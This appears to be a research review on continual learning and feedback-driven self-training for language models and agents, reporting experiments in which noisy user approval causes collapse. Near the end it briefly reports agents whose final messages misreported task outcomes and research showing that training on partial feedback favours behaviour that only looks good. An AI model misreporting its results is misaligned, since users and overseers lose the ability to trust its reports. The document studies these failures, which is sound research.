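
### Progressive networks and PackNet

An early form of isolation gives every task a network of its own. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a first network, which they call a column, on one task and froze it. For the next task they added a second column with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it and also the output of the corresponding layer in every older column:

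output of layer i in column k = f( W × output of layer i−1 in column k + sum over older columns j of Uⱼ × output of layer i−1 in column j )

Training changes only W and the U matrices, which are the lateral connections. These connections let the new column use what the old ones learned. The old columns can't change, so performance on old tasks can't improve or degrade, and backward transfer is exactly zero.

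The researchers tested this on video games, measuring each network's score over the course of training as a percentage of a fresh network's score on the same game. On 12 Atari games, a network with three frozen columns from other games averaged 141%, compared with 133% for ordinary fine-tuning of a whole pretrained network. On 3D mazes the averages were 491% and 235%, but the medians were only 115% and 112%, so a few mazes account for most of the difference. Isolation therefore did not slow learning compared with fine-tuning.

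Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that the network keeps growing, that it uses only a fraction of each new column, and that someone has to specify the task so that the software can pick the right column. The lateral connections grow fastest, from 45 sets per layer with 10 columns to 4,950 with 100. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) replaces each full lateral matrix with a low-rank one, as in LoRA. For a layer 512 units wide and a rank of 8, this cuts each connection from 262,144 weights to 8,192. Each connection also has a gate that training pushes towards 1 if the older column helps with the new task and towards 0 if it doesn't.

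*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) avoids growing the network by fitting several tasks into the same weights. Large networks have many weights they hardly need, so the method sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the freed ones on the next task. The second task uses both groups, and afterwards the method prunes and freezes the newly trained weights in the same way. A stored mask records which task each weight belongs to, and when the network runs on an old task, the method zeroes the weights trained for later tasks.

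In the main test, a network that already recognised 1,000 kinds of object learned to identify birds, cars and flowers in turn. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over all six orders of the three new tasks.

| Task | Separate network for each task | PackNet, 75% pruning | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds of object | 28.42 | 30.87 | 39.23 |
| Birds | 22.57 | 24.95 | 30.42 |
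| Cars | 13.97 | 15.75 | 22.97 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 9.75 | 15.21 |
| Total size | 2,173 MB | 595 MB | 562 MB |

Performance on the old task fell by 2.45 points when the first pruning removed three quarters of that task's weights, and it did not fall any further. With Learning without Forgetting, the error on old tasks kept rising as the model trained on new ones.

PackNet can run out of free weights. If each task keeps a quarter of those still free, 42% remain after three tasks and about 6% after ten. After 50 tasks, a network of about 134 million weights would have fewer than 100 free, so a year of weekly updates would need a larger network or a smaller share for each update. Later tasks can use everything the earlier ones learned, but the software has to know the task in advance because it can apply only one mask at a time.

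### A separate set of weights for each user

The need for a task label is less of a problem when each user gets separate weights, because the account identifies the user. Wuebker, Simianer and DeNero (2018), in *Compact Personalized Models for Neural Machine Translation*, designed such a system at Lilt, a company that makes software for professional translators. All users share one frozen translation model with 36.2 million weights. Each weight matrix of a user's model is the sum

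W = W_b + W_u

where W_b comes from the shared model and W_u is that user's own offset.

When a user uploads earlier translations, the system trains that user's offset on them in one batch. After that, it learns from corrections as the user works. The system suggests a translation of a passage, the user corrects it, and the system takes up to three gradient steps on the corrected text before suggesting the next translation. This has to happen within a few hundred milliseconds, and the system must load a user's weights quickly, so Wuebker and colleagues limited them to roughly 10 million numbers per user.

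To stay below the limit, they added a penalty called group lasso, which pushes whole matrices of offsets to zero so that the system doesn't need to store them. The final version stored 9.2 million numbers per user, about a quarter of the full model. The table shows its quality on English to German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Test set | Shared model | Compact offset, trained on earlier documents | Compact offset, trained on documents and then corrections | Offset for the whole model, trained on both |
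|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 (finance) | 35.7 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| User 2 (technical support) | 32.7 | 43.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| Autodesk corpus | 40.3 | 47.9 | 51.1 | 52.6 |
| Talks | 25.9 | 27.5 | 27.6 | 27.0 |

On six more language pairs, the compact version gained 14.3 points over the shared model on average, and the version with all offsets gained 15.5. The two users' texts came from real customers of Lilt, but the researchers replayed recorded translations instead of testing live.

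The results for User 2 also show the limit of isolation. Training on that user's corrections lowered the score from 43.1 to 39.1. Wuebker and colleagues point out that the test passages were a random sample of unconnected text with little repetition, so correcting one passage helped little with the next. Freezing the shared model kept this damage from reaching other customers, but not from affecting User 2, because all of that user's corrections went into the same offset.

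*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) brought the idea to large language models. Its method, OPPU, trains a private adapter on each user's history and also retrieves passages from that history for the prompt. OPPU beat the earlier methods on all seven tasks of LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. But each user in the benchmark does only one kind of task, such as tagging films. The adapter is also trained on the whole history at once, including interests that have since changed or that contradict each other.

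A private adapter can also harm the user it belongs to. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) stores one person's collected texts in the weights of a small model, with a loss of instruction-following as an accepted tradeoff. Turning the adapter off undoes the harm but also removes the personal knowledge.

Storage is the other problem. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla et al., 2026), an OPPU adapter had 4.19 million weights, so a million users would need about 4.2 trillion, several times more than most language models contain. The paper also found that much of this is duplication. It took 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, from one group of users' adapters, and these accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for 0.78%.

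Their alternative, LINEUP, trains a bank of small adapters on many users together and then freezes it. For each request, it selects a few adapters based on the request and the user's history. The only part that learns from an individual user is a list of eight numbers, which adjusts the model's internal features. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six LaMP tasks, outperforming OPPU and the other methods tested. One user's numbers can't interfere with anyone else's, and they benefit from what the bank has learned from other users. But they can only recombine what the bank already contains. If many users start to want something new, the developer has to retrain the bank, and learning from one user could again interfere with another. Sui and colleagues tested fixed histories and did not update the bank.

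### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A developer can also isolate new learning inside a shared model by changing only a few of its weights. In an early and extreme example, *Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation*, Michel and Neubig (2018) adapted a translation model to each speaker by changing only the bias of the output layer, which has one number per vocabulary word that makes the word more or less likely everywhere. This improved translations of TED talks in three languages. Changing the bias can teach a model which words a person prefers, but little else.

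Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, choose which weights to train anew at every step. Their method needs a model with a memory layer in place of one of the ordinary layers. The memory layer holds a million slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of trained numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the 32 slots whose keys match it best, and adds up their values, counting better matches more heavily. It does this four times in parallel, so a token uses at most 128 of the million slots.

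Because different texts use different slots, one might expect a memory layer to prevent forgetting by itself. It doesn't, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and nearly every text uses them. The researchers therefore update only the slots that are specific to the new text. They rank the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that characterise a document:

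score of slot i = (share of this batch's lookups that went to i) × log( (|B| + 1) / (number of background batches that used i + 1) )

B is a set of 1,000 random batches of pretraining text. Suppose a training batch makes 100,000 lookups. Slot P gets 40 of them, and 990 of the batches in B also used it. Slot Q gets 10, and 3 of the batches in B also used it. P scores 0.0004 × log(1,001/991) = 0.000004, and Q scores 0.0001 × log(1,001/4) = 0.00055, so Q ranks far higher although the training batch used it less. The gradient step then changes the values of the top-ranked slots, 500 in the main experiment, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The other slots still contribute to the output.

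The method needs no task labels or signals that a task has ended, which suits a stream of user feedback. A later question uses the changed slots only if its queries match their keys, so the method needs no separate mechanism to select weights.

### The stream of facts

The main experiment used a model with 1.3 billion weights and a stream of 1,000 facts, which the researchers made by rewriting questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection as statements. One fact was that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The researchers trained the model on one fact at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. They then tested it on the 1,000 quiz questions and on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, which was not used in training.

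With the same amount of new learning, the score on Natural Questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. In a second experiment, the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but scores on other tests again fell much more with full fine-tuning and LoRA than with sparse memory fine-tuning.

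Full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, a common optimiser with momentum, while the sparse method used plain gradient steps, because these settings worked best for each. The sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. With plain gradient steps, full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less than before but also learned less. The best LoRA run with plain gradient steps scored 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.14 on Natural Questions for runs whose updates were too small to change the model. That is a loss of about a third, instead of 71% with AdamW, but the sparse method scored above 0.7 on the new facts. The sparse method's advantage is therefore real, but its size depends on the settings.

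Other tests support the idea that the choice of slots matters. Full fine-tuning of the model with the memory layer caused far more forgetting, so the layer alone does not protect against it. Ranking slots only by how often the batch used them caused more forgetting than TF-IDF, especially when the method updated just 50 slots. Lin and colleagues also looked for the slots that the model used for both a question and every paraphrase of the matching fact. They usually found 100 to 500 such slots, and updating as few as 25 slots was often enough for a correct answer, as it was with the cat Vienna.

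However, the stream contained facts, not user reactions. A few rarely used slots can plausibly hold a fact about one television series, because it concerns few questions. But a user who asks for shorter answers wants a change that applies to almost every question, and TF-IDF excludes the slots that are active in almost every answer. Contradictory feedback would probably cause trouble too. If one user wants a formal tone and another a casual one for the same prompt, both updates are likely to select the same slots, and the later one will overwrite the earlier. The researchers say they chose a task for which database lookup already works well, and they name coding and learning from mistakes as the next steps.

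The method also needs a model with a memory layer, and most models don't have one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) replaces existing layers of a Qwen model with three memory layers. The model has half a billion weights. Discarding the old layers' trained weights immediately makes the model worse, so the new layers first have to train on general instructions until the model writes coherent text again. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) does much the same, using 50,000 assistant answers for this first stage, and then trains on 60,000 medical exam questions. Each training step changes at most 1.38 million weights, compared with about 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full fine-tuning.

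### Why one LoRA adapter is not isolation

A LoRA adapter leaves the main model frozen, but it doesn't isolate new learning if the developer keeps training the same adapter on each new batch of feedback. All the batches then share the adapter's weights, and the adapter is always on. In the warnings model, an always-on correction of (−1, 0) gives the weights (0, 1), the same result as training without any protection.

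In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained one rank-8 adapter on three tasks in a row, with 500 examples each and no replay. The tasks, in order, were judging whether central bank statements pointed to higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They used three models with about a billion weights each and ran everything with three random seeds. After each task, they used KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original model on a fixed set of reference prompts.

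| Model | Average accuracy on the three tasks, before → after all training | Backward transfer | KL divergence after task 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.40 → 0.32 | −0.193 | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.43 → 0.49 | −0.052 | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.38 → 0.59 | +0.030 | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 |

Gemma forgot severely. Its score on the central bank task rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with training, then fell to 0.31 after the science questions. Its average score ended up lower than before any training. Qwen forgot nothing on average with the same adapter size and data, so the adapter's small size doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

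All three models got worse at arithmetic when they trained on it, so a later task did not cause the drop. Gemma, for instance, fell from 0.34 to 0.14. The training examples gave only the final number, so the models may have learned to answer without working through the steps, although Paula and colleagues did not test this. Raw user corrections also often give the right answer without the reasoning.

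Across all 18 trained versions of the models, a larger KL divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation was strong when the tasks came in their original order (−0.85) but weak when they came in reverse (−0.29), so the researchers treat the divergence as a description of what has happened and not yet as a threshold for stopping. The study also uses only three short tasks and has no comparison with a separate adapter for each task. Separate adapters would have kept every earlier score, provided something chose the right one for each question.

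### Keeping feedback as text

The most extreme form of isolation changes no weights and stores the feedback as text, as the memory systems compared with OpenClaw-RL do. A user or developer can read, correct or delete this text, which they can't do with feedback stored in weights.

Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, gives the model a folder of text files and commands to list, read, write and edit them. The model writes a text, and a second model, playing the user, criticises it according to a private scoring guide. The first model then condenses the criticism into a general rule and saves it. For example, it turns "You failed to use synesthetic language in paragraph 2" into a principle about blending colours and sounds. For the next task, the model looks at the file names and reads the files that seem relevant before it writes.

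Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on short runs of three related writing tasks. After two rounds of feedback, the models with memory matched or beat versions that criticised and rewrote every answer, at a much lower cost per task. In a longer run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 12 tasks of different kinds in random order and built up eight files. It averaged 0.78 on the final tasks of each kind, compared with 0.52 without memory or feedback, so lessons about one kind of task survived while the model worked on others. But this was a small test, with only one model and 12 tasks, and Gallego expects that choosing files by name will become difficult once there are thousands.

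This difficulty can produce a loss that looks much like forgetting. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent with frozen weights carry out 200 examples of one task, then 200 of another, with a single growing memory, before testing it on the first task again. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, the first task involved going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, and the second was always to find an object. When each lesson was stored as a separate note, the notes from the first task raised success on the second by 15 percentage points, but success on the first task then fell by 10 points. The old notes were still in memory, but the second task had filled it with nearly identical notes about searching the grid, and the search software kept returning these instead.

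When the researchers stored the lessons from each attempt as one bundle, the second task gained 9 points and the first lost nothing. The form of the notes also mattered. In the same grid world and in a simulated household, complete logs of earlier attempts at an easier task lowered success on a harder one by 7.5 and 9.5 points, while short general lessons raised it by 9 and 6.5. Each result comes from two runs with 100 test cases, so differences of a few points may be chance.

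Storing what is learned for each task separately reduces interference in text memories as well as in weights. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) stored an agent's notes on repairing code by type of task and retrieved only the notes for the current type. With everything else the same, this raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 streams in random order, the separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one memory for all tasks and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory was slightly worse on average than no updates at all. Like separate weights, separate memories require knowing the type of task, which the benchmark supplies but a chat user doesn't.

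Differences of this kind are easy to miss in an ordinary series of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents with text memory, compares two kinds of task stream across coding, research and language understanding. In one, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones; in the other, the tasks have no such links. Memory designs differed clearly in how much they helped agents learn on the linked streams, but hardly at all on the unlinked ones. On the unlinked streams and on tasks outside the stream, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agents worse, even though their weights had not changed.

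## When the feedback itself causes the decline

Penalties, replay and separate weights protect old abilities while a model learns something new, but they don't screen the new examples for quality. If a developer trains on a bad example, replay repeats it in later training and a penalty makes its effect harder to undo. Kongsilp studied this problem in 127 runs of up to a year. Small language models trained every night on their own daytime work, and most comparisons changed only the judge that chose which attempts to train on.

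### A shopping agent that trains at night

In 115 of the runs, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model reads a request, searches the shop, and either buys something or runs out of its 15 steps. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request.

The nightly cycle works as described in the first section. Supervised fine-tuning trains the adapter to reproduce, step by step, the attempts that the judge accepts. The morning exam has 50 tasks, and its score is the average WebShop score times 100.

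The replay window holds 150 examples, and each step of an attempt counts as one. A successful purchase takes three or four steps, so the window holds 40 to 50 purchases. That is about two days' worth if the judge accepts 20 attempts a day, or about three weeks' worth if it accepts two a day.

The first experiment compared several judges, with five runs of 14 days for each.

| Judge | What it sees | Exam score, day 7 | Exam score, day 14 |
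|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The WebShop score; accepts 0.5 or more | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Whether the user chose to praise the result | – | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and its purchase | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | The same, plus the user's comment | 45 | 23 |
| No training | – | – | 14 |

The first row is an upper limit, because no real product has the true outcome for every request. With the stated verdict, at most seven attempts per run were accepted in two weeks, and none of them were failures. Three of those runs reached 54 to 61, and two stayed at 14 to 19.

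The self-judging runs learned almost as fast as the true-outcome runs at first, then lost most of what they had gained. To see whether they would recover, Kongsilp ran a year-long test of the version that also used the user's words. The average of its five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the runs at 0. A single true-outcome run stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks.

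Nearly all of this rise and fall comes from one routine, pressing the "Buy Now" button. Before training, the model bought something on 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps on the rest. After two weeks of training with the true outcome as feedback, it bought something on 99% of the tasks, in three steps on average. The average quality of a purchase barely changed, from 67 to 63. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average quality gives the exam scores, 13 before training and 62 after.

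### Adapters that protect old learning

If later training had simply overwritten the routine, an adapter built to protect earlier learning should have slowed the decline. Kongsilp tried four designs with the self-judge that also used the user's words:

- one adapter that keeps training, as in the other runs
- the same adapter with a learning rate that halves every four days
- a new rank-8 adapter every two days, with the older ones frozen
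- a new adapter every two days, each smaller than the last, with the older ones frozen

All four averaged 46 to 53 on day 7 and fell to between 26 and 38 by day 14.

Freezing the older adapters did not isolate the new learning. WebShop has only one kind of task, so whatever the newest adapter learned affected every purchase.

### When a loop of this kind climbs or falls

A rough calculation shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose the model succeeds on a share s of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures. Successes then make up sa / (sa + (1 − s)b) of the accepted attempts. If training makes the model succeed as often as its accepted attempts did, each round multiplies the odds of success, s / (1 − s), by the same factor:

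new odds = old odds × a / b

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has odds of success of 0.25. If the judge accepts 60% of successes and 20% of failures, the odds triple every round, and the success rate rises to 43% and then 69%. If those acceptance rates are swapped, the success rate falls to 8% and then 3%. Replay slows both the improvement and the decline because older examples stay in the mixture.

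A self-judge can start with a larger than b and then lose that advantage, because the nightly training changes the same model that does the judging. This would fit the rise and fall, but Kongsilp did not measure it. In the 14-day runs, 17% to 47% of what the self-judges accepted were failures, and among the self-judged runs, the share of failures only weakly predicted which ones ended badly.

Another difference between the judges may have contributed to the gap. With every judge except the true outcome, a rejected attempt got one retry, with the user's comment as a hint. If the judge accepted the retry, the retry became a training example, and the two attempts formed a preference pair for DPO. Every night, the loop replayed the 150 latest pairs with that morning's model as the DPO reference, a combination that can make training overfit a small buffer. Kongsilp acknowledges that part of the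 gap may come from the retries and pairs, but did not test the true outcome with them or self-judging without them.

### Polite thanks for a failed attempt

Kongsilp next moved the judging from the model to a separate reader, a frozen 0.6-billion-weight model with its own adapter. The reader receives the request, what the user did next and what the user wrote, but not the model's attempt. It scores the reaction as 100, 80, 20 or 0, or labels it unclear. Scores of 100 and 80 count as a yes, and the model learns nothing from unclear reactions.

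The first reader was trained on satisfaction labels from real chat messages. The simulated user in its test gave plain reactions, using one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, and did not respond a fifth of the time. Four of the five runs were at 34 to 59 on day 14, although no run had more than seven accepted attempts.

Kongsilp then made the users more realistic. When the model bought nothing, half of them gave up, 30% repeated the request and 20% left without replying. Another language model wrote their messages in styles from blunt to very polite, and a second reader model, trained on 47,800 reactions labelled by a 32-billion-parameter model, judged these messages. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered.

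Each of these three had trained on one to three polite farewells during the first night. In one case, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader scored this 100 with a confidence of 0.92, so the model trained on the attempt.

Failed attempts also carried extra weight because each step counted as an example, so 15 steps without a purchase counted as much as four or five successful purchases. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, counting each attempt once and training only after five new accepted attempts, but two of the five runs still ended at 0 to 3. After a collapse, the model produced almost only failures, which made up 96% to 100% of all the examples in the three collapsed runs of the original experiment.

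### Asking first whether there was a verdict

A third reader judges whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if it is, scores it. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, reluctant acceptance, silence and moving on to another request don't count as clear verdicts. The model learns from the reaction only if the reader is confident enough in both the judgment and the score.

On 2,622 reactions recorded in the earlier runs, the second reader classified 15.8% of the farewells and polite complaints as successes, and the third classified 1.0% that way. An untrained model buys nothing on about 80% of its 30 daily requests, and half of those users give up, so it gets about a dozen farewells on the first day. The second reader would accept about two of them as successes, which is close to what happened. The third would still accept one in about one run out of nine. In the experiment,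 one run out of five trained on a farewell on its first night and stayed at 0 for all 60 days.

The other four were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the true-outcome runs at 63. They fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, while the true-outcome runs stayed at 62. By day 60 they were no better than the self-judging runs. Only 2% to 10% of their examples were failures, but they had about two examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the true-outcome runs. The stricter reader accepted few real approvals, so the model learned from only 10% to 13% of its successes.

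Kongsilp leaves the cause of the fade open but doubts that a scarcity of examples alone explains it, because the first reader's runs had even fewer examples and held their gains to day 14. But the third reader's runs also held their gains to day 14, so the earlier experiment was too short to settle the question.

The replay window is another possible explanation. With two purchases a day, the model trains on many of the same purchases every night for about three weeks and could overfit to them. The stored preference pairs would also stay in use longer. Kongsilp proposes a test that limits the true-outcome judge to two examples a day. Running it with and without preference pairs would help separate the explanations.

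A larger reader might not solve the problem of politeness. The 32-billion-weight model that supplied the labels for the second and third readers also wrote some of the difficult reactions, yet it classified half of its own polite complaints and half of its own sarcastic remarks as approval. Methods without a separate reader face the same ambiguity. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their SDPO signal was sometimes weakly positive when the user changed the subject.

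### Results the user cannot see

Kongsilp programmed the WebShop user's reactions to depend on whether the purchase was right. In the remaining 12 runs, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights worked on τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings, orders and phone plans by calling software tools. A simulated customer talks with the agent, but success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees.

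In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to complete the task, but the customer thanked it and ended with "That is all I needed." The third reader scored this 100 with a confidence of 0.99. It interpreted the customer's words correctly, but the customer didn't know the task had failed.

Each model served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days. It was tested regularly on those two domains and on telecom, where it served no customers. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

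| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Accepted attempts a day | Accepted attempts that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 5.2 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 2.4 | 20% |

Before any training, the reader had accepted 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. The factor a / b is therefore 0.2, and a model that starts at 25% should fall to about 6% after one round and 1% after two. The larger model did fall to 2%, but the smaller one stayed at 35% with the same kind of examples. Kongsilp attributes this to the smaller model learning from only about two conversations a day, but the larger model learned from only slightly more. Wrong examples are clearly dangerous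 here, but their share alone doesn't predict which model collapses.

*GAUGE* (2026), a study of simulated users and automated judges, also found a gap between approval and success. Of the conversations a panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a / b was about 1 and a model could learn nothing about success from that approval. A judge that checked whether the task was resolved did better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall, so a / b was about 2.7.

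In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites for simulated users, the users believed that 56% of 800 failed cases were finished when the agent delivered its result. After a check of the website's actual state, the figure fell to 27%. Some of these mistakes came from the agents' final messages, which often misreported what had happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves more generally that if the people who give feedback see only part of the outcome, training favours behaviour that looks good to them.

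### Correct examples on too few subjects

The true-outcome judge on τ²-bench accepted only successes, yet the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. Small models succeed more often on airline tasks, so about three quarters of its training examples came from airline conversations, even though retail had more than twice as many training tasks. Airline scores rose. Telecom scores fell in all six true-outcome runs, by more than 10 points in four of them.

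Keeping only a model's successes skews its training data toward what it already does well. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports the same drift in models that train on their own correct solutions to problems with images. The original problems were balanced by difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1% of the self-generated examples and the hardest level almost disappeared. Over repeated rounds, problems the model always solved took up a growing share of the training data.

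Feedback can also be one-sided because of who gives it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) models this mathematically. In its equations, users tend to choose the model whose politics are closest to their own, and each model moves towards the average feedback of its users, which reflects their own positions. Users who leave a model no longer pull it back towards their views. Another term pulls every model towards a shared neutral position, much like a regularisation penalty.

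Kongsilp names balanced replay as a next step. It could correct some of the imbalance between airline and retail, but it could not protect performance on telecom, which never appeared in the training conversations.

### Which of these declines are forgetting

A falling score alone does not show that a model is forgetting. One check is to train on the old and new examples shuffled together and see whether the score still falls. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, shuffling prevented the decline.

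A decline caused by wrong examples is usually not forgetting. In a collapsed WebShop run, 96% to 100% of the examples would still be failures after shuffling, and a model that remembered all of them would still have learned to browse without buying. The year-long self-judging runs are less clear. Their fall from 52 to 5 would count as catastrophic forgetting on the usual formula, and early successes did drop out of the replay window. But the new examples concerned the same task and included many failures, so the model was partly learning what the judge had approved. Better protection against forgetting could delay such a fall, but it would also preserve any failures the judge had already approved.

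The decline seen with scarce examples remains unexplained. The new examples showed the same skill as the old ones and nearly all were correct, so training on them should have done little to move the weights away from that skill. The model did lose an ability during training, but overfitting to a few purchases would explain that just as well as interference would.

The drop in telecom is forgetting in the strict sense. Before training on other subjects, the model could do about a third of the telecom tasks. The training weakened this ability, and the right answers had not changed. Kongsilp calls it a loss of transfer because the model never practised telecom, but losing an ability from pretraining is also forgetting. This is the one case where the remedies from the earlier sections clearly apply, such as a KL penalty on telecom prompts or an adapter active only for airline and retail customers,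 though Kongsilp tested neither.

### How far these experiments reach

Across 97 WebShop runs of 14 days each, the share of failures among accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final exam score, or −0.61 without the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures for the judge to accept.

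The first night is better evidence because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader as judge, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. None of the other 13 ended that low. This comparison still pools three readers and two kinds of user.

Most conditions had three to five runs, so a single collapse could change an average greatly. On day 14, the third reader's runs averaged 45 and the true-outcome runs averaged 63. This difference is not significant on one standard test (p = 0.19) but is significant on a rank-based test (p = 0.01). On τ²-bench, one airline task is worth five points, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise. All the retail changes were below that threshold. The benchmark also had no untrained group for comparison.

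The third reader succeeded on WebShop partly because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second reader's mistakes. Its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's farewell. All the users were simulated, and the models were very small. A larger model may judge its own work better, so it may decline less with self-judging. The results of most WebShop runs also depended on whether the model completed a purchase, and subtler skills may not change so abruptly after one bad example.

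### Star ratings and search words on eBay

Approval from real users can also be a poor training signal. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected 148,000 star ratings from eBay users for Spanish translations of 69,412 English product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the users' (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with one another. The users may have been rating the picture, the product or the seller rather than the translation.

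The researchers then trained a translation model in several ways and measured its quality on product titles with BLEU.

| Training signal | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| Randomised star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| All logged translations, ratings ignored | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
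| Search words as rewards | 34.52 |

Using real ratings as rewards helped no more than using random ones. The large gains came from training on the logged translations, regardless of their ratings, because the starting model had not been trained on product titles.

The search signal came from shoppers' behaviour and didn't require anyone to judge a translation. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, the site searched its English titles and showed translations of the results, and the shopper clicked on one. The training rewarded words in the translated title that matched the query. For example, one shopper searched for a bicycle lock using "candado", but the title used "cerradura", so the reward favoured "candado".

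This supports the claim that implicit signals beat ratings, but the BLEU advantage over ordinary training on the same logged translations was only 0.13 points. The share of title words that matched the query, which the training rewarded, rose more clearly, from 63.2% to 68.1%. Kreutzer and colleagues tested only product titles and queries, after a single round of training, so the results don't show whether the model got worse at translating other text.

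Kongsilp suggests a similar approach for assistants, using purchases, returns, edits and cancelled bookings as feedback. A returned item can reveal a failure the user couldn't see when thanking the assistant, but only after a delay. Nobody has tested this in a long nightly loop.

### Complaints and praise in real chats

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned users' complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4 classified user messages in 148,715 WildChat conversations and found signs of satisfaction in 5,447 and of dissatisfaction in 13,582. The scheme counts gratitude as satisfaction, so the loafers shopper might have counted as satisfied too, but the pairs start from complaints. In the main version, the answer that drew the complaint becomes the worse one in the pair, and GPT-4 writes the better one from a summary of what the user wanted.

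One round of training on these pairs raised the small model Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2. Pairs that GPT-4 produced and judged without any users raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the users. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher with the pairs made without users (40.6%) than with the pairs based on user feedback (39.4%). When each model wrote both answers in its own pairs, Qwen 2 scored 42.6% with users' preferences and 38.3% without them. Shi and colleagues warn that complaints are overrepresented in their data and that some users want harmful answers. They added an instruction to keep answers safe but do not consider it foolproof.

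Praise can be accurate by the user's standard and still be a bad training example for the developer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were thanking the model for not refusing an inappropriate request, or praising it to encourage harmful answers.

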